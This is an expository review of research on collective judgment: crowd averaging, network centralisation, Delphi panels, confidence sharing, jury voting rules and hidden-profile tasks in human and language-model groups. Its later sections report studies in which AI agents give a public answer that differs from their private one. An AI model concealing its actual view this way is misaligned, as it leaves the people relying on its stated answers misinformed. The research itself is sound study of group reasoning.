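Suppose four people guess 60, 80, 90 and 130, the truth is 100, and each person gives their own guess half the weight (α = ½). The table shows their estimates after one revision. In the last two rows, one central person sees everybody, while the others see only that person.

| Who sees whom | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
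|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guesses | 60 | 80 | 90 | 130 | 90 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 80 | 87 | 90 | 103 | 90 |
| Person 1 is central | 80 | 70 | 75 | 95 | 80 |
| Person 4 is central | 95 | 105 | 110 | 103 | 103 |

When everyone sees everyone else's guesses, the guesses move closer together and the average stays at 90. When one person is central, the average moves towards that person's guess, which doubles the error in one case and nearly removes it in the other. If the group kept revising, the central person's first guess would count for half of the final consensus, even in a group of 40.

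An equal network can improve the average too, if the people whose guesses are furthest off are the most willing to change them. Suppose everyone sees everyone else's guess, but Person 1 gives only a fifth of the weight to their own guess of 60. Their new estimate is 92 instead of 80, and the group's average rises from 90 to 93.

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) tested these predictions with 1,360 people online. Participants looked at a picture and estimated a quantity, such as the calories in a meal, then revised their answer twice. In the network conditions, they were in groups of 40 and saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to. In one type of network, everyone had the same number of links. In the other type, one randomly chosen person had many more links than the rest. Participants knew nothing about the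 network, and the screen looked the same in both types. The researchers ran 13 groups of each type and a control condition without social information.

In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent, about as much as Lorenz's results suggest. But individual errors fell by 23 per cent, and the error of the group's average by 10 per cent. In the control condition, individual errors fell by only 3 per cent and the group's average did not improve, so practice can't explain the gain. People who started closer to the truth revised their estimates less, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours. As in the example of Person 1, this gave accurate people more influence.

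Centralised networks did not reliably improve the average estimate. Its error fell by 43 per cent when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group the other way. The messages were equally short in both kinds of network, so the difference came from who received them.

Lorenz and colleagues found no gain for the group. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a dissertation that includes the same experiment, attributes this to low statistical power, as his simulations suggest that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. But the questions also differed, and the starting estimates can change which network is better. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with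 4,002 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. If a few wild guesses have pulled the average far from the truth, following one randomly chosen person may well be better than following the average.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method deliberately restricts communication. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described it in 1963 as a way for experts to pool their judgement without the usual problems of a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A moderator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median, without names and often with the reasons people gave. The experts answer again, and the process repeats until they agree or stop changing their answers.

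Each restriction addresses a particular problem. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, and the private first answer keeps anyone from starting from someone else's number. Repeated rounds let people change their minds without having to admit it publicly. Because the moderator decides what to pass on, a talkative member can't become the centre of the network.

According to Gürçay and colleagues, a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied with them in two more. Delphi groups also did better than independent estimates in most comparisons. This is encouraging but thin evidence about meetings, partly because a Delphi panel differs from a meeting in several ways at once. Its advantage might come from anonymity, the extra rounds, or the time each expert spent thinking alone.

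Giving panels reasons as well as numbers seems to help. In a 1974 experiment, panels that received both statistics and reasons were more accurate than panels that received only statistics. In a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl, either kind of feedback was better than none. The Zurich students' format was close to a Delphi panel without the reasons, and Gürçay and colleagues suggested this as one explanation for the lack of improvement. A Delphi panel can also fail to use what its members know, because people tend to give too much weight to their own first answer and the summary can obscure an accurate minority view.

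### What conversation adds to the numbers

Gürçay and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to estimate 16 quantities, such as the height of the tallest building in the world. Everyone answered each question twice. Some students worked alone, while others were in groups of 8 to 10 and had 90 seconds to chat by text between their two answers. Some groups were paid according to each member's own accuracy, and others according to the accuracy of the group's median. Each of the three conditions had 92 to 96 people.

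People working alone did no better on their second attempt. In both chat conditions, second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. For example, in the chat condition with individual payments, the median error for the Earth's circumference at the equator (about 24,900 miles) fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100. On some other questions, such as the percentage of Americans with a pet, talking didn't help. Paying people for the group's accuracy made no consistent difference.

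It is less clear that the conversation itself caused the improvement. The chat page also showed a table of everyone's first estimates and confidence, and no condition tested the table without the chat. Most of the tests also compare individuals' errors, which can shrink when people move towards the middle of the group. The researchers modelled this movement as a weighted average of a person's own guess and the group's median. For example, a member of a group of ten who thinks that four others will do worse gives 40 per cent of the weight to their own guess and 60 per cent to the median. The model reproduced most of the gain in accuracy without using the content of the chat.

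All the categories of chat comment together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, though groups that offered more estimates and changed them more often did slightly better. On every question, the group's second answer was less accurate than its best member's first guess, but nobody knew in advance who that member would be.

In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), Minson, Mueller and Larrick found that whether pairs estimate more accurately by discussing or by averaging depends on the question. Discussion was more accurate when answers could fall anywhere in a wide range, because partners caught each other's largest errors. If one person thinks a city has 80 million inhabitants and the other thinks 2 million, the average is 41 million, but in a short conversation they will probably realize that most countries have fewer than 80 million people. When the range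 had natural limits, as with percentages, discussion after independent estimates was about as accurate as averaging.

Discussion did harm when partners had not first made their own estimates. It narrowed the range of answers they considered, whatever the type of question. Minson and Mueller, who had earlier studied pairs that talked before committing to a number, point out that such a pair's answer doesn't combine two independent inputs, because interaction gives the partners a shared perspective. Making independent estimates first takes only a few seconds, so it is probably the easiest improvement for a group that plans to talk anyway.

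Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, combined discussion with averaging. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, then formed groups of five, and 280 of these groups discussed each question for a minute and agreed on an answer. Averaging everyone's first answers reduced the error by 52 per cent compared with individual answers. Averaging the groups' agreed answers gave an error about 49 per cent lower than averaging the first answers.

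Even the average of four group answers, which involves only 20 people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. This can happen in the jar of sweets example, where the average of 5,000 independent guesses is still off by about 100 because people tend to guess low. Suppose that discussion halves this shared error to 50, and that the answers of different groups vary with a standard deviation of 150. The average of four groups then has a typical error of √(50² + 150² ÷ 4), or about 90. Keeping the groups separate matters because one group's remaining mistakes can still cancel out another's.

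When asked how they reached agreement, groups most often said they had shared arguments and reasoned together, according to a commentary broadcast by Delaware Public Media. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so a condition in which groups could exchange only numbers would have provided stronger evidence. The experiment covered only trivia questions, but Dezecache and colleagues (2022) later reported a similar advantage for small groups that forecast future events. The design has influenced research on AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used panels of only three or four people, partly because earlier work had found that a minute of discussion in a small group was enough to help.

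Large groups can also benefit from discussion. Mercier and Claidière, in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested 1,958 people in groups much larger than five. Discussion improved both individual answers and the group's combined answer on logic and mathematics problems, where one person can show the others why an answer is right. On factual questions, it improved individual answers, but the combined answer sometimes stayed the same.

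A conversation also creates its own network, since some people talk more and some are more persuasive. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses this to explain why some studies favour Delphi-style exchange and others favour open discussion. A talkative member has the same effect as the central person in Becker's networks, and can make the average better or worse depending on the group's initial estimates. The average is less likely to get worse when people's confidence matches their knowledge. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about their research, Ike Silver and Barbara Mellers said they found that teams gained more from discussion when members were aware of how much they knew.

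### Two people and a faint signal

Confidence matters even more when people judge something they only glimpsed, because they have few reasons to offer. In each trial of *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had a slightly different contrast. Each partner decided privately which display had contained the odd patch, and if they disagreed, they talked freely and made a joint decision (*The role of metacognition in human social interactions*).

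A person's sensitivity, *s*, measures how quickly their accuracy rises as the contrast gets stronger. The researchers compared several models of what partners might tell each other, and the one that fitted best was confidence sharing:

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) ÷ √2

In this model, each partner has an impression *x* that contains random noise of size σ, and sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ. Each partner conveys the ratio *x*/σ as a single degree of confidence. The pair adds the two ratios and follows the sign of the total. The signal in this total grows with *s*₁ + *s*₂. Each ratio has noise of size 1, so the noise in the total is √2, which gives the formula.

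If both partners have a sensitivity of 1, the pair has a sensitivity of 2 ÷ √2, or 1.41. If the second partner's is only 0.25, the pair's is 1.25 ÷ √2, or 0.88, which is worse than the better partner alone. The pair does better than the stronger partner only if the weaker one is at least 41 per cent as sensitive. Pairs can do worse because a confident report from a poor observer sounds the same as one from a good observer. Partners who could convey *x* and σ separately would give the weaker one less weight and reach √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better partner's sensitivity.

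The table translates this into accuracy for a signal that the better partner detects 84 per cent of the time.

| | Better partner | Weaker partner | Pair sharing confidence | Pair that also knows each other's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partners | 84% | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| Very unequal partners | 84% | 60% | 81% | 85% |

The experiments agreed with the confidence-sharing model. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that pairs with similar sensitivities beat their better member, while very unequal pairs did not. The unequal pairs did clearly worse than they would have if they had known each other's reliability. They could talk freely, including about who was the better observer, but apparently this didn't lead them to weight their judgments correctly.

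In *Learning to Make Collective Decisions*, the same researchers then had 14 pairs share their choices and confidence ratings on a five-step scale without speaking, while another 15 pairs shared both and could also talk. The pairs who could talk did not outperform their better member. Confidence ratings rose during the session in both conditions, but faster among the pairs who talked. Ratings become less useful when people rate everything highly. The samples are small, but they suggest that adding speech to a confidence scale doesn't always help.

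A simple rule can replace discussion in some pairs. *Does interaction matter?* compared joint decisions with a rule that always takes the more confident person's answer. The rule worked well when the partners were similarly reliable, but did far worse than interaction when they were not. Interaction evidently helped unequal partners correct for some, but not all, of the difference in reliability.

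Pairs also do better when they agree on what their words mean. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes work by Fusaroli and colleagues in which partners gradually came to express confidence in similar language, and the pairs that did so most gained the most accuracy. It also describes how confidence made pairs do worse than individuals on questions where most people are confidently wrong, because the more confident partner is then more likely to be mistaken.

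One contrary result may reflect something other than the messages. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, pairs who searched for a target and could exchange only restricted messages did worse than people working alone. But the pairs' first responses, made before any communication, were wrong 34 per cent of the time, compared with 19 and 23 per cent in two groups of isolated observers. The messages can't have caused those early errors. The pairs may have put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise, or they may just have been worse observers.

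### Voting against your own evidence

A committee that votes on a verdict can't average its answers, and its voting rule affects how members should use their evidence. Suppose three jurors have to decide whether a defendant is guilty. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. They all want the correct verdict and consider a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad. The jurors can't communicate, and all three must vote guilty to convict.

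A juror's vote changes the verdict only if both other jurors vote to convict. If those two vote according to their clues, both saw evidence of guilt. A clue of guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3 and a clue of innocence divides them by 7/3, so two clues of guilt and one of innocence leave the odds at 7 to 3, or a 70 per cent chance of guilt. A juror whose own clue indicates innocence should therefore vote to convict. But if everyone reasoned this way and always voted to convict, a vote to convict would reveal nothing about the voter's clue, and jurors would do better to follow their own clues.

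Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the resulting equilibrium in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Jurors whose clue points to guilt always vote to convict, and those whose clue points to innocence vote to convict just often enough that they are indifferent between the two votes. In the example, they do this 31 per cent of the time with three jurors and 65 per cent of the time with six. The table shows the consequences.

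| Jurors and behaviour | Innocent defendant convicted | Guilty defendant acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity, all follow their own clue | 3% | 66% |
| Three, unanimity, equilibrium | 14% | 50% |
| Six, unanimity, equilibrium | 19% | 48% |
| Three, who share their clues and follow the majority | 22% | 22% |

In this equilibrium, doubling the size of the jury makes it more likely to convict an innocent person, even though unanimity is supposed to protect the innocent. The last row has the lowest total error. Juries in that row convict more innocent people than juries in the other rows, but these jurors consider both mistakes equally bad.

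### From a straw poll to free talk

The clues in this example are equally reliable and have only two possible values, so each juror can share all their evidence with one word in a straw poll. Since the jurors want the same thing, they have no reason to lie.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this in groups of three and six. Participants had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each jar held ten balls, seven of them in that jar's colour, and each participant privately saw one ball. Some groups decided by majority, while others could give one of the two answers only if the vote was unanimous. Half of the conditions added a straw poll before the final vote.

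Without the poll, between about a third and a half of the people whose ball pointed to the "innocent" jar voted for the other jar under unanimity, roughly as the theory predicts. With the poll, most people reported their ball honestly and then tended to vote with the majority of the reports. But groups made the equivalent of convicting the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. This is probably because people sometimes vote unpredictably, and a single vote to acquit blocks a unanimous conviction.

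A straw poll loses information when some members know more than others. Suppose one juror's clue is right 95 per cent of the time and the other two jurors' clues are each right 60 per cent of the time. If they follow the majority in a straw poll, they reach the correct verdict 82 per cent of the time, but if they follow the best-informed juror, they reach it 95 per cent of the time. In a conversation, that juror can show why their clue is reliable by saying "I was standing right next to him". A confidence scale could convey much of the same information, as long as people use it consistently.

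Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, replaced the poll with free chat. Their groups of nine had a similar task with jars and balls, and decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. In some groups everyone wanted the same outcome, while in others members had conflicting interests. Without chat, the three voting rules led to clearly different decisions, broadly as theory predicts. Chat made these differences much smaller and the decisions more efficient under every rule. Members mostly told the whole group the colour of their ball, even when their interests conflicted.

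By a rough calculation, if nine jurors with the clues described above need unanimity and can't talk, their equilibrium verdict is wrong about 34 per cent of the time. If they share their clues and follow the majority, the error rate falls to about 10 per cent. Nearly all of this improvement would be a presence effect, since nine one-word reports would be enough. The two experiments can't show whether chat adds anything beyond a poll, because the groups differed in size and in their members' interests. Chat should matter more where members' evidence differs in quality or where they need to explain it, as in a hidden profile.

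### When talk makes the voting rule irrelevant

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) had already given a theoretical reason to expect such a result. It models a group of *n* members in which a conviction requires at least *k* votes. The members may have different evidence and preferences, and can communicate without restriction before they vote. The paper proves that every rule from *k* = 2 to *k* = *n* − 1 has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes.

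The proof starts from any equilibrium under one of these rules, which gives a verdict for each combination of evidence. Under a different rule, the members can use the discussion to settle on the same verdict and then all vote for it. If one of nine members votes differently from the rest, there are either eight votes to convict or one, so the verdict is the same with a threshold of five or seven. Nobody can gain by changing their vote, and members have no more reason to lie in the discussion than they did under the original rule.

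Unanimity is different because one member who dislikes the conclusion of the discussion can block the verdict by voting against it. Some agreements that would hold under a majority rule therefore collapse. Every outcome that is possible under unanimity is also possible under the other rules, but they also make some outcomes possible that unanimity does not.

The theorem describes which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one a group will reach. Under any of the intermediate rules, everyone could ignore the discussion and vote to acquit, since no single vote would make a difference. A committee that decides by majority may therefore still reach a different decision from one that requires two-thirds, because people expect different things from the two rules. The theorem also requires unrestricted discussion. If members can only take a straw poll, they may be unable to express what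 they know or agree on how to use it, and the voting rule can matter again.

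## When each member holds part of the evidence: what gets said and what is withheld

The jurors in the last examples could pass on all their evidence in one word. In many real groups, members hold different facts, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. The members have to share their facts and then change their minds because of them, and a message format can help with the sharing without helping them change their minds.

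### Counting the evidence

Suppose a three-person hiring panel is choosing between Ana and Ben. Every finding from the reference checks favours one of the two and counts equally, so the better candidate is the one with more findings in their favour. All three panel members have read the same briefing, and each also has three private notes. The numbers follow a design that *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used with groups of language models.

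| Evidence | For Ana | For Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Shared briefing | 1 | 3 |
| Each member's private notes | 2 | 1 |
| What one member sees | 3 | 4 |
| Everything pooled | 7 | 6 |

Before any discussion, all three members vote for Ben, although Ana is the better candidate. If each member then discloses one note for Ana, everyone counts 5 to 4 in her favour. If each instead discloses the note for Ben, everyone counts 6 to 3 for him. The group hears three new facts in both cases, so the number of facts disclosed is a poor guide to whether the decision will be right.

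Partial sharing may also leave the group's preference unchanged. If each private finding is mentioned with the same probability *m*, a member expects to hear 4*m* new findings for Ana and 2*m* for Ben, bringing the totals to 3 + 4*m* for Ana and 4 + 2*m* for Ben. Ana leads only when *m* exceeds one half. A format that raises disclosure from 20 to 40 per cent would double the number of private findings shared, but the typical member would still favour Ben.

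The panel could find the right answer without mentioning any notes, by using the corrected pooling described earlier. Each of the three members reports a lead of one for Ben, which adds up to three. That total counts the briefing's lead of two for Ben three times, so subtracting the two extra copies takes away four and leaves Ana ahead by one. This wouldn't work in the evacuation task, where the fire matters only to someone who also knows that the truck was heading for the tunnel.

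### Why people talk about what everyone knows

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985. They found that group members were more likely to mention and repeat facts that several of them knew than facts that only one of them knew. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 25 years of such experiments. According to Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, this meta-analysis found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on facts only one member knew, and that they were significantly less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them.

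Shared facts come up more often than private ones partly because more people can mention them. If each of three members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 30 per cent, a private fact has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact all three know has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³). This difference arises even if nobody prefers familiar facts or wants to hide anything.

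*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people also tend to share facts that support the option they already favour. On the hiring panel, this would lead all three members to share their notes in Ben's favour.

### A facilitator who doesn't know the answer

A facilitator can try to correct this by drawing out quiet members and keeping track of what they say. Alsobay's team tested the idea with 281 groups of five people, who chatted by text for ten minutes and chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city's score was its number of good facts minus its number of bad ones. On the full evidence, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but on each member's own sheet, Myloria led with 3 and Eldoron had only 1 or 2.

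Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth person or the language model GPT-4o, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Neither kind had any information about the cities.

| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
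| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, a clear increase. One likely reason is that the model addressed members by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. But the decisions did not improve, and the differences in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, GPT-4o's effect on the success rate could be anywhere from a drop of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 6.

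The middle row suggests why the extra facts didn't help. In 60 per cent of the groups without help, a member who counted the facts in the chat would have picked Eldoron, yet only 31 per cent of groups did. Their choices also followed the evidence about Myloria, the early favourite, more closely than the evidence about Eldoron. These groups had trouble weighing facts as well as disclosing them. The measure of disclosure also included facts that everybody already had.

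A second experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), gave a more encouraging result. In it, 138 groups of three people chose among three candidates for a faculty job. After each new chat message, the language model GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus. If the best score was high enough, the model wrote that message. In some groups everyone saw it, while in others each member had a private facilitator. The model never saw the candidates' ratings.

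Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate. With either kind of facilitator, shared or private, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent). Groups with a shared facilitator disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups with none. Groups with private facilitators disclosed an average of 1.9, not significantly more than groups with none, but they improved as much as groups with a shared facilitator. More disclosure is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

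Agreement may explain some of the difference. Córdova's team counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and a unanimous correct vote also earned everyone a bonus. Groups with facilitators sent about 60 per cent more messages signalling agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members already favoured the right candidate, a facilitator who persuaded the third would raise this score but not the majority measure that Alsobay's team used.

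The second task was probably easier too. Its participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they could find the answer by counting. Each member's sheet also favored a different candidate, so groups began with a disagreement to explain, whereas the groups choosing a city began with a false consensus. The two experiments also differed in their models, group sizes and timing of messages, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Running the newer facilitator on the city task would be a good way to find out.

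### Groups of language models

HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li and colleagues built, suggests that language models do not pool facts better than people, even though they can reread the whole discussion before every message. Across 15 models, groups got 30.1 per cent of answers right after discussion, while single agents with all the evidence got 80.7 per cent right. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent, and discussion did not help groups of GPT-5 Nano. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

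Li's team chose most of the tasks from 200 that GPT-4.1 wrote, keeping the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and rarely solved when given only their own share. This makes it unlikely that the groups failed because the tasks were too hard for one agent. But the results describe groups in which almost no one starts with the right answer, which will not be true of most decisions.

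On the three tasks that people also tried, GPT-4.1 agents were correct 0.8 per cent of the time before discussion and 23.3 per cent after it. When they had all the facts, they were correct 73.3 per cent of the time. Discussion therefore closed about 31 per cent of the gap for the agents, compared with just over half for people.

The agents did not know that their information differed. When Li's team told them, accuracy on the three tasks rose to 36.7 per cent, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent. In the transcripts, agents in weaker groups tended to agree immediately on the option that the shared facts favoured, while those in better groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

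More conversation did not solve the problem. Accuracy was 23.3 per cent after 15 rounds and 13.3 per cent after 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion added about 35 points in groups of three but less than 1 point in groups of seven. However, the larger groups had new tasks, with only five at each size, so some of this decline may be due to the tasks.

Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. An objector can stop a group from settling too early, but can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts.

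### Making agents disclose their facts

Li's team then tried three other formats. In the first, software added all of an agent's information to its first message. In the second, an extra agent acted as secretary and summarised the facts disclosed so far after each round. The third had two stages. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 18 tasks.

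| Format | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Disclose everything first | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The bottom row shows that these models could use the facts once they had them. The secretary helped GPT-4.1 much less, because a summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned.

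The two-stage format is more practical, since agents choose what to share and don't need to know that their information differs. It combines a request for facts with a request for criticism, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The final scores are probably a better guide to how well the format works than the gains are, because ordinary discussion did far worse here than on the benchmark as a whole, where GPT-4.1 groups of four got about 32 per cent right and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups got 55 per cent.

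In these tasks, groups did much better with a restrictive format than with free conversation. The reverse was true in most of the social dilemmas, where players used free conversation to make promises and explain a plan. The agents in HiddenBench mostly used it to agree with each other, and the stricter format made them share evidence instead.

Limiting message length may have the opposite effect. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) restricted how much agents could write in a hidden-profile task, and in most settings the agents mentioned the key facts less often. The accuracy figures are all multiples of a third, which suggests very few runs, so they can't show whether the limit made decisions worse.

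### Choosing the next question

A fixed schedule treats every discussion alike. The system that Babu's team tested, also called Consilience, decides after each message what the group needs next. Every agent reports a probability for each option, and software calculates how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree. The software also tracks whether recent messages have added evidence or merely repeated it. A controller then chooses one of four requests:

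- challenge the leading answer;
- explain a disagreement;
- provide a new fact;
- hear from someone who has said little.

The first two requests go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average, and the other two go to the agent who has spoken least. Some versions of the controller can also end the discussion and call a vote.

On HiddenBench, accuracy averaged over 12 models was 26 per cent when agents took turns and 83 per cent with a controller that followed fixed rules. A single agent with all the evidence scored about 70 per cent. On a second benchmark, about planning travel, groups taking turns got 50 per cent right and groups with the best controller got 67 per cent, while agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them got 37 per cent. Discussion can evidently help a model use facts that it would overlook in one long prompt.

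It is less clear that the gain comes from timing each request well. The system asks agents for facts that nobody has shared, while the agents who took turns were not asked for them. A fairer comparison would make the same requests on a fixed schedule. Li's two-stage format comes close to this, and its scores of 73 to 80 per cent suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking at all. Accuracy fell most when Babu's team removed the simplest option, calling on an agent who had said little, and least when they removed the request to explain a disagreement.

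Before accepting a request, the system tries every alternative from the same point in the discussion and measures how much each improves a score based on uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and similar quantities. Its statistical guarantee limits how far the controller's choice is likely to fall short of the best alternative on that score in a given round. It doesn't guarantee that the final answer is likely to be right. A version without this check scored 84 per cent across 15 models, so the check probably adds little accuracy, and it takes several times as many model runs.

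### Stating one answer while holding another

Agents can also keep their disagreement to themselves. Mansuri's team modeled this by giving each agent a private answer and a public answer, either of which can be right or wrong. In each round, an agent sees the latest public answers of several others and notes the majority answer. Four things can then happen.

| Step | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
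| Withholding | An agent who disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer | *c* |
| Adopting | An agent who has done this takes the stated answer as its own | *a* |
| Reconsidering | An agent who has stated its own answer thinks again | *ρ* × the share of visible answers that differ from its own |
| Correcting | An agent who thinks again ends up with the right answer | *r* |

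The question is whether a few agents with the right answer can turn around a group that is almost entirely wrong. Let *Z* be the small share of agents who privately have the right answer. In each round, three things change it:

- A share *c* of these agents withhold, and a share *a* of those adopt the wrong answer. This loses *caZ*.
- The other agents in this minority speak up. Everyone they see disagrees, so they think again with probability *ρ* and end up wrong with probability 1 − *r*. This loses (1 − *c*)*ρ*(1 − *r*)*Z*.
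- Their statements make others think again. If each agent sees *q* answers, one dissenting statement makes each observer reconsider with probability *ρ*/*q*, but about *q* observers see it. Each statement therefore wins over *ρr* agents on average, for a gain of (1 − *c*)*ρrZ*.

Together, these give

new *Z* ≈ *Z* × [1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*], where *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1)

The quantity *γ* is the net correction rate, or how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. The minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* has to be below

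*c*\* = *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*)

A group can tolerate withholding up to a threshold rate, which equals the correction rate divided by the sum of the correction and adoption rates. Others see a statement only in the following round, and this delay affects how fast the minority grows but not the threshold.

For example, if *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, then *γ* = 1 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.6 and *c*\* = 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold 40 per cent of the time, the bracket equals 1 − 0.2 + 0.36 = 1.16, so the minority grows by about 16 per cent a round. If they withhold 70 per cent of the time, the bracket equals 0.83 and the minority dies out. Raising *a* to 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.4.

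If agents never adopted what they stated (*a* = 0), the threshold would be 1, and the right answer could spread as long as some agents spoke up. If reconsidering were no better than a coin toss (*r* = 0.5), *γ* would be zero and speaking up would not help. The threshold also depends on each agent following the majority of at least three others. A group above the threshold can still reach the right answer if enough of its members start out right.

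### Testing the threshold

To estimate these rates, Mansuri's team had groups of five agents respond in a strict format. In each of three rounds, an agent gave a private answer and a public answer, and could choose one of its private notes, by number, for software to show to everyone. The agents could not argue in their own words. The team also asked for the private answer again in a separate query, because a model that has just given a public answer tends to keep its private answer consistent with it.

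The format let agents share enough evidence to solve the task. In the hardest version, each agent held two notes for the better candidate and one for the other. If five agents had used the first two rounds to share their notes for the better candidate, they would have seen 11 findings for that candidate and 4 for the other before giving their final answers. Any failure therefore came from what the agents chose to share and how they responded to it.

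Across nine models and several sets of instructions, discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate was above its own threshold. Agents withheld least when told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, and most when told to value cohesion. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark, but it was unclear on a third benchmark, where agents answered in free text. The estimated threshold there was zero, so groups were not expected to recover from a wrong majority, but discussion still helped a little.

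Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Turning this reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, made discussion more useful in all six models tested. Agents corrected themselves more, and most were less likely to privately adopt the majority's answer, but there was no consistent change in how often they withheld information. Models that reasoned tended to disclose the notes that supported their own choice. The older and weaker GPT-4o mini disclosed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it used that evidence less well once it was available.

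The word "withholding" suggests more concealment than was measured. An agent counted as withholding whenever it first disagreed in private and then publicly gave the majority's answer, even if new evidence had persuaded it in between. In the models that reasoned, the private answer had usually changed too, so they were closer to changing their minds, perhaps too easily, than to hiding a disagreement.

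Mansuri's team also set the withholding rate directly in four models. When software replaced every dissenting public answer with the majority's, discussion brought almost no gain. Much of this result follows from the test's design, because each group was scored on its most common final public answer, and the software made those answers match the earlier majority.

In the opposite test, software replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so that no agent could withhold its view. This helped GPT-4o mini but had little effect on the other three models, whose private and public answers already matched. Mansuri's team had predicted this result. It means that hidden disagreement did not hold those three models back, so making them state their private answers can't be the remedy.

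The model also leaves out the facts agents hold and tracks only whether their answers are right or wrong. It underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority, which happened when private evidence reached the group. The formula has no term for a single decisive fact that can persuade everyone at once, even if only one agent had the right answer before. The threshold is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how often a given group will succeed.

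### What a format can fix

Mansuri's team found that a group's accuracy was roughly the share of rounds in which it disclosed enough evidence, multiplied by the share of those rounds in which it then answered correctly. A group that discloses enough evidence in half of its rounds and answers 80 per cent of those correctly will be right about 40 per cent of the time. Perfect disclosure would raise this to 80 per cent, while perfect use of the evidence would raise it only to 50 per cent.

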